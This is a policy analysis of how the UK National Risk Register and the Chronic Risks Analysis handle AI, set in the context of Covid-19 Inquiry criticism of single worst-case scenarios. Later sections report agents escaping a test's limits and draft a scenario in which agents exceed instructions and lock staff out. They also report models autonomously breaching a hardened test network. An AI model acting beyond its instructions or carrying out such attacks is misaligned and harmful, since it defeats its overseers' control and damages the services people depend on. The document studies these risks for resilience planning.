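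The July figure was about 140 times too high as a forecast, but officials had not offered it as one. They knew very little about how many infected people would die, and a planner who in July prepared for only 457 deaths would have been relying on luck. The problem was mostly how people understood the figure. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response in 2010, was uneasy about reasonable worst cases because people could read them as predictions. Hallett shares this concern and recommends setting out several scenarios, "up to and beyond" the reasonable worst case.

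Officials also corrected their worst case for swine flu quickly once they had evidence, reducing it by a factor of 65 within about three months. The standing scenarios in a risk register don't get that kind of correction, because most describe events that have not started.

In April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed most of the UK's airspace for six days, and airlines across Europe cancelled about 100,000 flights. The public register had no entry for volcanic ash. Aviation rules required pilots to avoid ash altogether, and nobody had settled how much of it a jet engine could safely take in. Within days, regulators and manufacturers agreed on a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre, and flights resumed.

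This case could support arguments both for and against writing scenarios. The authorities improvised a limit in under a week without one. But they could have agreed the same limit years earlier if somebody had written a scenario, because it would have made it obvious that a limit was missing. The government added volcanic eruptions to the public register in 2012.

Officials still often add or revise entries after an event. The UK Government says in its guide to the 2026 register that a new entry for digital resilience failure builds on the global IT outage of July 2024, and that the power outage entry includes lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. This is sensible, but it doesn't help with a risk that has not yet caused an emergency anywhere.

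### What outside reviewers concluded

In January 2021, the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the first external review of the NSRA. The Academy wanted a range of scenarios, less emphasis on likelihood, and a cross-government study to map how risks connect. Walport, Vallance and the former minister Oliver Letwin told the Inquiry that focusing on likelihood was a mistake, and Hallett agreed that likelihood should carry less weight.

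The House of Lords committee that examined extreme risks in 2021 was more concerned with who does the work. It found the system too centralised and secretive, and thought it gave too little attention to unlikely but very damaging events. The committee wanted a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer, but the government instead appointed a Head of Resilience inside the Cabinet Office. In *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the House of Lords National Resilience Committee was still asking for something stronger, with a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and a Chief Resilience Officer at the top rank of the civil service.

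In *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (March 2026), the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, examined a single entry in the risk register. Eruptions on the sun can disrupt satellites, aviation and power supplies, and in 2025 the government put the chance of a severe event within five years at 5–25%. The risk has been on the register since 2011, so departments have had fifteen years to act on it.

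The auditors praised the Met Office's forecasting, which the government has paid to develop since space weather joined the register. But they found that responsibilities were still unclear, that exercises to test the plans had been limited, and that the government had never decided how much disruption it would accept. Without that decision, nobody can work out how much preparation is enough. The centre of government also did not fully know how each sector would respond, or whether the sector would use a space weather plan or a general one. This closely resembles the fifth flaw in the Covid-19 report.

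### Recommendation 3 and the government's reply

Hallett's third recommendation was that the UK and devolved governments move away from "a reliance on single reasonable worst-case scenarios". The full text, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, lists six things a new approach should do. The UK Government (2025) replied in January 2025 that it broadly agreed with the Inquiry's recommendations. The table compares its reply on each point with what had happened by late 2026.

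| What the Inquiry wanted | The government's reply, January 2025 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| A wider range of scenarios | Keep one worst case as the benchmark, but give variations more prominence | A review of the method is considering multiple scenarios, with changes from 2027 |
| Attention to prevention and mitigation | State the assumptions behind each scenario more clearly during 2025 | The 2025 pandemic scenario still assumed no mitigation |
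| Analysis of combined risks | Extend a digital tool that shows how risks connect | In November 2026 a Lords committee found that plans still dealt with one crisis at a time |
| Long-term risks | Assess chronic risks separately | The government published the Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025 |
| Effects on vulnerable people | Improve the guidance issued in October 2024 | Departments received updated guidance in November 2025 |
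| Account of the UK's capabilities | Pilot an assessment based on preparedness instead of likelihood by 2026 | Officials assessed 23 response capabilities in 2026, with a team to challenge the results |

The UK Government has done most on the points it could meet by adding something, such as a new analysis or new guidance, and has been slower to change the scenarios themselves. In its reply, it said that Cabinet Office guidance already requires departments to generate multiple scenarios. But the 2016 guidance had a similar requirement, and Hallett found "only very limited" planning for multiple scenarios in the 2016 and 2019 assessments. Since that requirement did not prevent the problem before Covid-19, the current one gives little reassurance.

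The pandemic entry has changed somewhat since 2019. An extract from the 2022 NSRA, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes a pandemic of a novel pathogen with no assumed route of transmission. In the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office based the scored scenario on an influenza-like illness but listed variations with other pathogens, some of which spread in other ways. The scored scenario assumed 840,000 deaths, close to the 820,000 assumed in 2019, and still did not assume that behaviour or government action would slow the disease.

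The plans have changed more than the headline scenario, which has barely moved. In its 2026 pandemic strategy, the UK Government considers five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. The health department has been working on a response plan for each. This partly corrects the reliance on flu, because a disease that spreads through water or insects calls for different measures from one that spreads through the air.

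The government has also tested its pandemic plans in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, which involved national, devolved and local bodies. Early findings from the exercise fed into the strategy published in March 2026. The Cabinet Office aimed to deliver the full report in winter 2026, although the Inquiry had recommended publishing such reports within three months of an exercise. For each catastrophic risk, the UK Government has drafted a document setting out who would take decisions and how.

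Outside pandemics, most risks still have one scenario. The Cabinet Office confirmed in July 2026 that the register and the NSRA set out "a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk". The matrix in the UK Government's guide to the 2026 register has 65 numbered risks, and 60 of them appear as a single point. The other five, including flooding and power cuts, have two to four points each. Some single points are averages of several sensitive scenarios, so the classified assessment probably has a little more variety than the public register.

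In its second report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) again listed planning for multiple scenarios among its lessons for future emergencies.

### The case for a single scenario

The government's main defence is that a challenging but plausible worst case is the right benchmark for general capabilities. Somebody has to decide how many hospital beds, generators or trained staff to pay for, and a range of scenarios leaves that decision open. A council planning mortuary space from pandemic scenarios of 20,000, 200,000 and 840,000 deaths still has to pick a number.

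In a related argument, Hammond told the Inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything, so the system relied on identifying useful capabilities through good risk assessment and adapting them quickly to whatever happened. Hammond also doubted that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had the staff to develop multiple pandemic scenarios. Letwin criticised the focus on likelihood, but still told the Inquiry that no amount of planning would be sufficient: "Fore-knowledge is never complete: surprises occur."

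Preparations for pandemic flu were of some use against Covid-19, a virus that nobody had planned for. The Coronavirus Act of March 2020 drew on a draft bill for pandemic flu, and hospitals used protective equipment from the flu stockpile.

The argument works well when the possible emergencies differ mainly in size. Swine flu was a much smaller version of the pandemic that officials had prepared for, so they could scale down their plans. But the argument works badly when emergencies differ in kind. Preparing for 820,000 flu deaths did not give the UK a national system for testing and tracing, and preparing for a million would not have either. For those risks, a second scenario is worth having if it would lead planners to buy or build something that the first would not.

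This would also limit the extra work. Only about half a dozen entries in the 2026 matrix have the top score for impact, and departments could start with those. Asking for multiple scenarios for these risks seems modest, given that a pandemic fell between two of them. Three scenarios for each of the register's 95 entries would mean 285 sets of scores, which may well be more than the Cabinet Office can manage.

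The defence also depends on the general capabilities being available when needed, which the government had done little to check until recently. The auditors found that central government did not know which sectors were relying on general plans for space weather, which is a reason for doubt. The 2026 review of 23 capabilities is a more direct test, but it measures preparedness against planning assumptions drawn from reasonable worst cases, so it is least likely to find gaps in preparedness for anything the scenarios leave out.

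## How has AI entered the UK registers since 2023?

Since 2023 the government has described AI as a national risk, but as a long-term pressure that makes other problems worse. It has not published a scenario or scores for AI itself. Ministers say that one department's internal register includes scenarios for loss of control of AI.

### The 2023 register

The August 2023 register covered 89 risks, none of them an AI event, but it mentioned AI in two other places. In the foreword, Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, named it as a technology that brings both opportunities and risks. In a few pages on chronic risks, the UK Government described AI as a risk it was still examining, and gave the examples that AI could increase harmful misinformation and that the country could become less competitive if it handled the technology badly. The second example may be as much about getting too little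 out of AI as about the harm it could do.

Those pages had a box on each of four risks, and three of the boxes included a figure for the scale of the problem. The UK had already warmed by 1.2°C, drug-resistant infections killed an estimated 7,600 people a year in the country, and organised crime cost it at least £37 billion a year. The box on AI had no estimate of harm and was mostly about policy, including a new taskforce on foundation models (large models that can do many different tasks) and plans to host the first global summit on AI safety.

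In the box, the government also repeated its promise from that year's AI white paper to set up a central function to identify and monitor AI risks, so it was already planning to track these risks outside the NRR. The AI risk register that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) began does the kind of work the white paper described.

The timing probably explains why the 2023 text was so thin. Officials finished the classified assessment behind the register in autumn 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they had just taken chronic risks out of it. They must have written the passage on AI later, because it refers to policies from 2023. They added it to the public document without putting it through the scoring process that produced the other entries.

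In 2023 officials wrote that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". From 2025 they described AI more narrowly, classing it as a chronic risk and dealing with its acute risks in entries about other things, such as cyber attacks.

### The January 2025 edition

The next edition changed the process more than the treatment of AI. The UK Government explained on publication that it was the first register to use the NSRA's rolling updates. These updates applied to acute risks, which did not include AI, though they ought to suit a technology that changes every few months. According to the Business Continuity Institute's summary, *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), the edition again had 89 risks in nine themes. A minister later told Parliament that the edition referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk.

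The government said in 2023 that it was creating a separate process for chronic risks, and it published the result 23 months after that year's register. In the meantime, planners could learn from the registers that AI was a national risk, but not how serious officials thought it was or what they expected it to do.

### How officials assessed chronic risks

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (CRA) lists 26 risks in seven themes. One of them, end-to-end encryption, has no entry because officials were still reviewing their analysis of it. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science designed a new method for the work.

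They first described the present situation by reviewing the literature on each risk and asking experts in government and universities to challenge their reading of it. To look ahead, they used existing government scenarios and ran workshops where there were none. They then mapped how the risks affect each other to find which chronic and acute risks were most likely to interact.

Officials said they did not use the NRR's approach because chronic risks are "systemic and enduring", which makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective".

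This is a good objection to the way the NRR measures likelihood. An NRR entry needs the chance that an event will happen at least once in two or five years, which makes no sense for climate change because it is already happening. But officials could instead give probabilities for how much harm a chronic risk will have done by a certain date. Suppose they thought that by 2035 AI had a 60% chance of displacing 1% of jobs, a 30% chance of displacing 5% and a 10% chance of displacing 15%. The expected loss would be 3.6% of jobs (0.6 + 1.5 + 1.5), and the least likely outcome would account for over 40% of it.

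Those percentages are invented, and officials would find real ones hard to defend. This difficulty comes from the evidence and has little to do with whether a risk is chronic. The government has the same problem with rare attacks and accidents, but still scores them in the NRR.

Leaving out probabilities also allows the CRA to contain opposing forecasts. The entry on skills shortages lists accountants among the workers whom AI could gradually replace, then lists accountancy among the fields in which AI may make people more productive without entirely replacing them. Either could happen, or both in different firms, but a business deciding whether to train accountants can't tell which outcome officials consider more likely. The entry also repeats a forecast that automation will affect up to a third of UK jobs, without connecting it to either outcome.

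The CRA also comes with instructions for organisations that want to write their own scenarios. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, writes short accounts of how they could combine, and follows the consequences for up to 20 years. In the worked example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, which locks a victim's files until somebody pays. Firms respond by trying to hire more security staff, but there aren't enough skilled people, so many firms stay exposed.

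This scenario includes AI, but it is an exercise for businesses and has no scores. It also isn't a reasonable worst case, because the CRA recommends starting with a session in which "nothing is rejected as too improbable". But it then advises groups not to dwell on very utopian or dystopian futures, and to ask about the upside whenever a discussion gets too gloomy. A group that followed the first piece of advice and raised the possibility of an AI catastrophe might soon be steered away from it by the second.

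Unlike the NSRA, the CRA is a snapshot. The government plans to publish a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. That is a long gap for AI, though it may be short enough for slower-changing risks such as plant pests. Officials wrote in the AI entry that the computing power used to train models was doubling every three to four months, citing a 2023 government review. At that rate, it would grow between 8 and 16 times in a year, and between about 4,000 and 65,000 times in four years. Growth is unlikely to continue at that pace for four years, but if officials even roughly believed that figure, they had a strong reason to review the AI entry more often than the others.

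### What the AI entry contains

The four-page AI entry concentrates on frontier AI, although officials noted that many of the same risks apply to other systems. It covers many topics briefly, and officials quantified only computing power.

Much of the entry is about how people can misuse AI to create convincing disinformation, commit fraud, produce child sexual abuse material and carry out cyber attacks. Officials expected easier access to AI, particularly to open-source models, to help less skilled attackers in the short term. They also described data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data to distort its output.

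Bias can do harm without an attacker. A model trained on data that reflect prejudices about race, gender, ability or class may treat people unfairly. Officials warned that the effects could be worst for groups who are already vulnerable, and that a lack of diversity among developers could add to the problem.

The entry's predictions about jobs are cautious. Officials thought frontier AI might lead businesses to combine human and AI work more often than to automate work fully. They considered repetitive roles in finance and insurance especially exposed, and noted that the government would collect less income tax if fewer people had jobs. They were uncertain how many jobs would be lost and created in the longer term. AI could also open some work to more people by reducing the skill required.

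Officials were also concerned about the concentration of power. Training a leading model takes large amounts of data and computing power, which favours a few big technology companies. According to a separate CRA entry on those companies, their dominance gives them more money to develop AI, which concentrates the risk. The companies that own the leading AI tools in turn gain capability and power from them.

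The AI entry does not mention loss of control. The closest reference is in the definition, which lists "outpacing safety measures" among the challenges of rapid progress but does not explain what could happen if safety measures fell behind. The harms described in the entry come from misuse by people, flawed data or economic changes, and none involves an AI system acting outside human oversight. The section on long-term uncertainties covers jobs and a possible arms race between countries, which could make international agreement on misuse harder.

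The method does not easily explain the omission of loss of control. Workshop participants may raise improbable futures without having to assign them a probability, so loss of control fits more naturally there than in a register of scored emergencies. Officials may have discussed it and decided to leave it out, or they may have considered it a matter for DSIT.

The entry's examples of mitigation are research bodies: the NHS AI Lab, a laboratory for AI security that the government announced in 2024, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. These may help prevent harm, but the examples include no plan for what hospitals or councils should do after an AI incident. That is consistent with how the government expects to manage chronic risks, through policy rather than emergency response.

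### The links from AI to other risks

The map at the end of the entry connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the dominance of technology companies, and the disproportionate impact of risks on vulnerable people. The other two are acute risks from the NRR. One is cyber attacks, which AI could make more sophisticated. The other is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, which officials linked to AI because somebody might use frontier AI to design a biological weapon.

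The most serious claim about AI in the entry is the link to biological weapons, which appears only as a short label on a diagram. In the 2023 register, the government put a larger-scale CBRN attack in the top impact band. If AI made such an attack even slightly more likely, that could matter more than a large increase in fraud. The diagram can't show this because it doesn't indicate the size of each link.

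The same limitation affects the CRA's overall conclusions. Officials counted the links between risks to find which risks matter most to the whole system. Weak international institutions had the most direct effects on other risks and vulnerabilities, and threats from hostile states had the most links in total, including 11 to acute risks. Terrorism, cyber security and climate change tied for second in total links. AI was not among the highest-ranked risks, but this is weak evidence of how dangerous it is, because a risk with two links could do more damage than one with twenty if one of the two led to a pandemic.

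The count is more useful for deciding where to intervene. Officials found that the dominance of technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it. They concluded that the government would have to tackle it directly, because progress on the other risks and vulnerabilities would do little to reduce it.

### What ministers told Parliament in 2026

On 20 February 2026 a member of Parliament asked the Cabinet Office whether the next NRR would include scenarios for loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from 25 February, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the government kept all the risks in the NRR under review so that they were the best scenarios for emergency preparedness. He did not say whether the next edition would include loss of control. He noted that the 2025 register and the CRA treat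 AI as a chronic risk, and disclosed that DSIT's AI risk register contains scenarios for loss of control.

In the same answer, Jarvis said the register covers the "full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK", including risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. On that description, it is broader than the AI entry in the CRA, which leaves out loss of control. Jarvis did not say how many scenarios the register has, what happens in them, how likely officials think they are or which organisations would have to respond.

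Officials have written scenarios for loss of control, so an inability to describe the risk evidently doesn't explain its absence from the NRR. That absence also doesn't mean that the government considers loss of control too unlikely to matter. Jarvis described a test of whether a scenario helps with emergency planning. A serious risk could fail that test if planners had nothing useful to do about it, or if an existing scenario already covered the consequences. Jarvis did not say whether either of those was the reason.

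Jarvis described the AI risk register as belonging to a single department and did not mention any arrangement for sharing it with local responders, who receive a version of the NSRA. If its scenarios are not shared outside central government, they can still influence AI policy, but hospitals can't use them to test their plans.

The department responsible may also have changed. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published a speech by the government's AI minister, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). If that department has taken over DSIT's work on AI, it is presumably now responsible for the register too.

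DSIT received related questions on the same day in February, including one about whether current risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. Kanishka Narayan (2026) replied on 5 March, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government had set up the AI Security Institute to deepen its understanding of these risks and to make their evaluation "more scientifically rigorous and reliable". This is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't answer the question. If anything, it implies that the modelling still needed improvement.

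In another answer that day, Narayan said that the government's preparations allowed for AI advancing very quickly and transforming both society and national security. The CRA's AI entry, published eight months earlier, describes recent progress as rapid but forecasts gradual changes in crime, work and public trust. The possibility the minister described in March 2026 was therefore more dramatic than the one in the CRA.

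### The new risks of July 2026

The 2026 register added seven risks. The Cabinet Office's press release *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) presents the new cyber attack risks as coming "amid a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence". The table shows the five additions that concern digital systems. Its descriptions of the attacks and of the digital failure come from Infosecurity Magazine, and its scores for the two failures come from the matrix in the official guide.

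| New risk | What happens | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Attackers steal data from one or more shared data centres. Recovery takes days to weeks, and restoring the information could take years | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Malware leaves a water company unable to see or control its systems. Recovery could take several months | 5–25% | Moderate |
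| Cyber attack on police systems | Police lose access to intelligence, and investigations and prosecutions suffer. The worst effects last several days | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Disruption to data infrastructure | Data infrastructure fails on a national scale without an attack | 5–25% | Significant |
| Digital resilience failure | Communications, transport, border control, finance and emergency services shut down | 5–25% | Significant |

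Officials rated both failures as more damaging than any of the three attacks. The stated likelihoods are the same, but they cover two years for the attacks and five years for the failures, so the attacks are probably more frequent.

AI does not cause any of these events. A malicious person or group carries out each attack, and the digital failure scenario is based on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which began with a faulty software update. The press release connects the scenarios to AI only loosely. In the guide to the register, the UK Government explained the water scenario differently, saying that attackers had already targeted the water sector. AI may have made the new scenarios more urgent, but officials had grounds for adding them even without AI.

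The new entry on interference in democracy is similar. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it covers attacks on election infrastructure, harassment of candidates and voters, leaks of hacked information, and "deterioration of the online information space". AI could contribute to that deterioration, and misinformation was the first AI harm the government named in 2023. But when the Cabinet Office announced the entry, it cited new rules on political donations and did not mention AI in connection with the entry.

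The other additions are a serious disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. The press release and the guide together list eight new risks instead of seven, possibly because the police and criminal justice risks count as one. The government also removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies. Adding seven risks to the 89 in the 2025 register and removing one gives the 95 in the 2026 register, so it cannot contain an unannounced entry on AI.

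AI is also missing from the guide's list of the most significant risks, which ranges from pandemics to heatwaves. The guide mentions AI as an example of a chronic risk. So although the government wrote more about AI in 2026 than in 2023, it still treated AI as something that affects the emergencies in the register.

### How AI is supposed to affect the scores

The government deals with this by requiring the owner of each acute risk to provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, worsen it. This is stricter than the practice for combinations of acute risks. In *National Security*, a written answer from March 2026, Jarvis (2026) said only that officials encourage policy makers to identify linked and compound risks at each update.

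The guide gives an idea of what the evidence might be for cyber attacks. AI can automate the launch of an attack, which makes attacks faster and more efficient and lets less skilled people attempt them. In the method for malicious risks, this would raise the estimate of attackers' capability, and so the estimated likelihood of an attack. The department responsible for CBRN attacks would similarly have to ask whether AI helps someone design a weapon.

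This is a sensible way to handle AI as a tool. The people who assess attacks on water companies know more about water companies than an AI team would, and they can judge whether better malware would make much difference. This approach also avoids counting the same attack twice, once as a cyber risk and once as an AI risk.

The drawback is that AI could have a large overall effect without changing any score. Suppose the register has ten attack scenarios, each with a 6% chance of happening within two years, and AI raises each chance to 9%. All ten still score 4, because that band runs from 5% to 25%. But if the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one happens rises from 46% (1 − 0.94¹⁰) to 61% (1 − 0.91¹⁰).

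The attacks might not be independent, since attackers could use the same AI tool against several targets at once. That would lower the chance of at least one attack in this example but raise the chance of several together, which would be harder for emergency services to manage. Each owner looks at one risk, so somebody else would have to notice the pattern. The guide says the government monitors how AI affects the risks in the NRR, but it gives no total for that effect. It also doesn't specify whether an owner's evidence on AI has to change the score or can simply go in the text.

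The rule cannot be applied when the NRR lacks a suitable acute event. The register has entries for cyber attacks, so an owner can explain how AI worsens them, but it has no entry for a loss of control, so no department has to explain how AI worsens that. The register does include some of the consequences of a loss of control, such as a power cut or a data centre failure, under other causes, and the government could argue that this is enough for emergency planning.

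In October 2026 the AI minister went further than the July register in a written statement to the House of Commons, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). The minister wrote that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI systems behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions, and announced a specialist capability to respond to major ones. Such an incident would fit the government's definition of an acute risk.

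## Should AI have its own worst-case scenario, and what would it say?

To give AI an acute entry, officials would have to describe one severe incident, score its likelihood and impact, and tell responders what to prepare for. The government has preferred to treat AI as a chronic risk that makes other emergencies worse. This works fairly well for cyber attacks, because a department is already responsible for each attack scenario and can change its score. But it works badly for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools, because no entry in the register covers serious damage that agents do without anyone intending it.

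### The case for treating AI as chronic

Most of the AI-related emergencies that officials describe are already in the register. UK government officials judged in *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a 2023 assessment, that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. Later evidence on cyber attacks mostly agrees. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on cyber attacks, concluded in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. In November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said he expected more incidents "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find old weaknesses on a much larger scale, as Martin (2026) reported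 in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

If that is right, a separate AI entry would describe the same data thefts and water supply failures as the existing entries. Two departments might both prepare for the same event, or each might assume the other was doing it.

Climate change offers a precedent. It is a chronic risk that needs no acute entry of its own, because the register has entries for the emergencies it causes, such as floods and heatwaves. The same approach would only partly work for AI, because existing entries in effect cover AI-enabled attacks but not incidents involving AI agents.

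Supporters of the current approach also argue that emergencies with different causes have common consequences. The cause of a power cut makes little difference in the first few hours, but it matters more during the recovery. A storm passes, but an attacker, or an AI agent still working on its task, may undo repairs as engineers make them. Responders would have to know the cause before they could safely restore a service.

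General capabilities can also fall short if too many places need them at once. Suppose ten water companies share enough tankers to supply two of them. That is enough if companies fail one at a time, but only half of what is needed if a single campaign stops four. The government could reply that this is a reason to have more tankers, and that no AI scenario is needed to see it. In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK Government already advises infrastructure operators to consider how their plans would work if, for example, power and water failed together.

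The last argument is that one vivid scenario could mislead people. An entry about an AI system escaping control could distract planners from fraud or job losses, as the flu scenario distracted them from other diseases, and it might be out of date within a year. However, planners without an official scenario will probably still imagine one, perhaps from a film or the news, and no expert panel will have checked it. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended using several scenarios to avoid this kind of distraction, and that would work for AI too.

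### Who has asked for an acute entry?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks, criticised the 2023 register for leaving AI out of the acute risks. CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) lists AI first among ten areas for further development. It gives accidents, cyber attacks and false information as examples of risks that AI could make worse.

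Officials have a fair answer to two of these, since cyber attacks already had entries and false information usually does its damage gradually. Accidents are a better example because an accident caused by AI has an owner only if it happens in a sector the register covers.

CLTR also wanted the assessment of acute risks to consider how quickly a risk develops and how well existing safeguards work, as well as how likely it is. For chronic risks, it asked for an assessment that looked 15 to 25 years ahead and included extreme outcomes. The government could adopt both ideas without moving AI to the acute list. The proposal for chronic risks would have made it harder to leave loss of control out of the Chronic Risks Analysis.

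In August 2023 CLTR published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a briefing paper, with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) traced risks to three stages in an AI system's life: design and training, immediate use, and longer-term spread through society. They thought that if general-purpose systems kept improving quickly, it might be impossible to predict every risk from their use, and governments would then also need to act earlier, on how companies develop and first release their models.

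The paper supports doing more about AI, but it isn't really an argument for a register entry. Its key recommendations are about reporting, good practice and regulation, and its framework does not quantify or compare the risks. A minister who accepted the reasoning might well spend the money on prevention instead of on planning for the aftermath.

Two of the recommendations would still help anyone writing an entry. Janjeva and colleagues wanted the government to collect and share analyses of AI incidents systematically, which would supply some of the missing evidence on likelihood. They also proposed "red lines" in critical infrastructure so that people, not autonomous agents, would control functions such as the power supply. The impact of an agent incident depends heavily on what the agents are allowed to control, which a department would currently have to guess.

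MPs have shown more interest in AI risk than in giving AI its own worst-case scenario. The most direct request was the February 2026 parliamentary question about loss of control. In April four MPs asked for new entries in the register, but they were concerned about the country's lack of digital sovereignty, or roughly, control over the technology it depends on (Berry, 2026, *Calling for changes to the national risk register*). In September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister asking for an update after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

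### Scenarios that officials could borrow

A department could start from the 2023 assessment, which covered only the period to 2025 because the technology was moving so quickly. In it, officials listed the main dangers, including cyber attacks, help with weapons and the loss of trust in information, and warned that there would almost certainly be risks they had not anticipated. One item, in which a large organisation uses AI inappropriately and the unintended consequences lead to cascading failures, is close to an agent incident. The officials did not estimate how many people these dangers would affect.

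The International AI Safety Report, backed by more than 30 countries, is a broader and more recent source. According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026), the second edition found growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyber attacks. Because the report reviews scientific research on general-purpose AI, it is good evidence for an expert panel, but a British department would still have to work out how each danger could affect British hospitals or water supplies.

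Published risk-pathway models are closer to what the register needs. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) observed that people usually discuss AI catastrophes vaguely, without the steps that would lead from today's systems to a disaster. The paper breaks each of six risks into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. This breakdown lets a critic challenge one step without rejecting the whole scenario.

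Chin also treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The government could do the same by putting the sudden version in the classified assessment and leaving the gradual one in the Chronic Risks Analysis. This would avoid deciding whether AI as a whole is an acute or chronic risk, which isn't a very useful question about a technology with so many uses.

The pathway models are limited for this purpose because they do not assign probabilities and they cover much larger disasters than most register entries do. Chin gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe, while the register's top impact band begins just above 1,000 deaths. Many AI incidents that would overwhelm the emergency services would not be catastrophes in Chin's sense.

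### Two draft entries

The drafts below follow the register's steps as far as public information allows. Both events are invented, and the descriptions cover consequences only.

| | AI-enabled attack on several essential services | Serious incident caused by autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A hostile group uses AI to attack five organisations in one week, including a water company, a hospital group and a data centre. All five lose control of their systems | A supplier's agents do routine work for hundreds of organisations. They exceed their instructions, change records and lock staff out |
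| Main effects | A large population loses its water supply, hospitals cancel treatment and businesses lose data | Hospitals, councils and payroll firms suspend services because they can't tell which records are correct |
| Duration | Worst effects last days to weeks. Full recovery takes several months | Two days to stop the agents, then several weeks to check the records |
| Assumed precautions | Ordinary defences, with no warning of the attack | Working backups, but no quick way to stop all the agents at once |
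| Deaths | 205–1,000 | 9–40, mostly from delayed treatment |
| Economic cost | Billions of pounds | Hundreds of millions of pounds |
| Impact | Significant (4) | Moderate (3) |

The impact figures for the attack come from the 2026 register's new scenarios for attacks on data infrastructure, water and the police, all of which officials rated moderate. The moderate band runs from 41 to 200 deaths, so five such attacks together would kill between 205 and 1,000 people, which is almost exactly the range of the next band up.

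Simply adding up the harm from five attacks may understate the total, because the victims would be competing for the same few specialists. It may also overstate the total, because the attacks probably wouldn't all be as bad as the register's worst case for a single target. A score of 4 seems a reasonable compromise.

The figures for the agent incident have a much weaker basis. If the agents could only read records, there might be no deaths. If they controlled hospital equipment or the power supply, the toll could be far higher than 40. Two competent officials could score the impact anywhere from 1 to 5, depending on what each assumes the agents can access.

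The assumed precautions matter just as much. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament in September 2026, Narayan (2026) said that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented that summer's agent incidents. A scenario in which every organisation follows best practice might therefore contain no incident to score. But Narayan also said the affected organisations had met the cyber security standards that applied to them. A realistic scenario should assume ordinary precautions, which are evidently not always enough.

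### How likely is the attack?

The usual approach would start from the existing entries. Officials gave each of the three attack scenarios a 5–25% chance over two years, and we can take 15% as a typical figure for all five targets in the draft. If the attacks were independent, the chance of all five happening in the same two years would be 0.15⁵, or about 1 in 13,000, and the chance of all five in the same week would be much smaller still. Either chance scores 1 for likelihood. If the attacks only ever happened together, as parts of one campaign, the chance would be the full 15%, which scores 4.

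The answer therefore depends mostly on whether one group could run several serious attacks at once. In the past this would have taken a large team of skilled people. AI could remove that need, so evidence on what models can do without human help bears directly on the score.

The government's AI Security Institute tests this on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models have now solved it, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December.

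GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the test network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counted 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median cost was $168, far less than the cost of hiring a team of hackers.

The conditions were easier than a real attack in some ways. The AI Security Institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Nobody was actively defending the network, whereas staff at a real company might notice an intruder and shut it out. Even so, a model getting through a hardened network on its own for a few hundred dollars is strong evidence that skilled labour no longer limits attackers as it used to.

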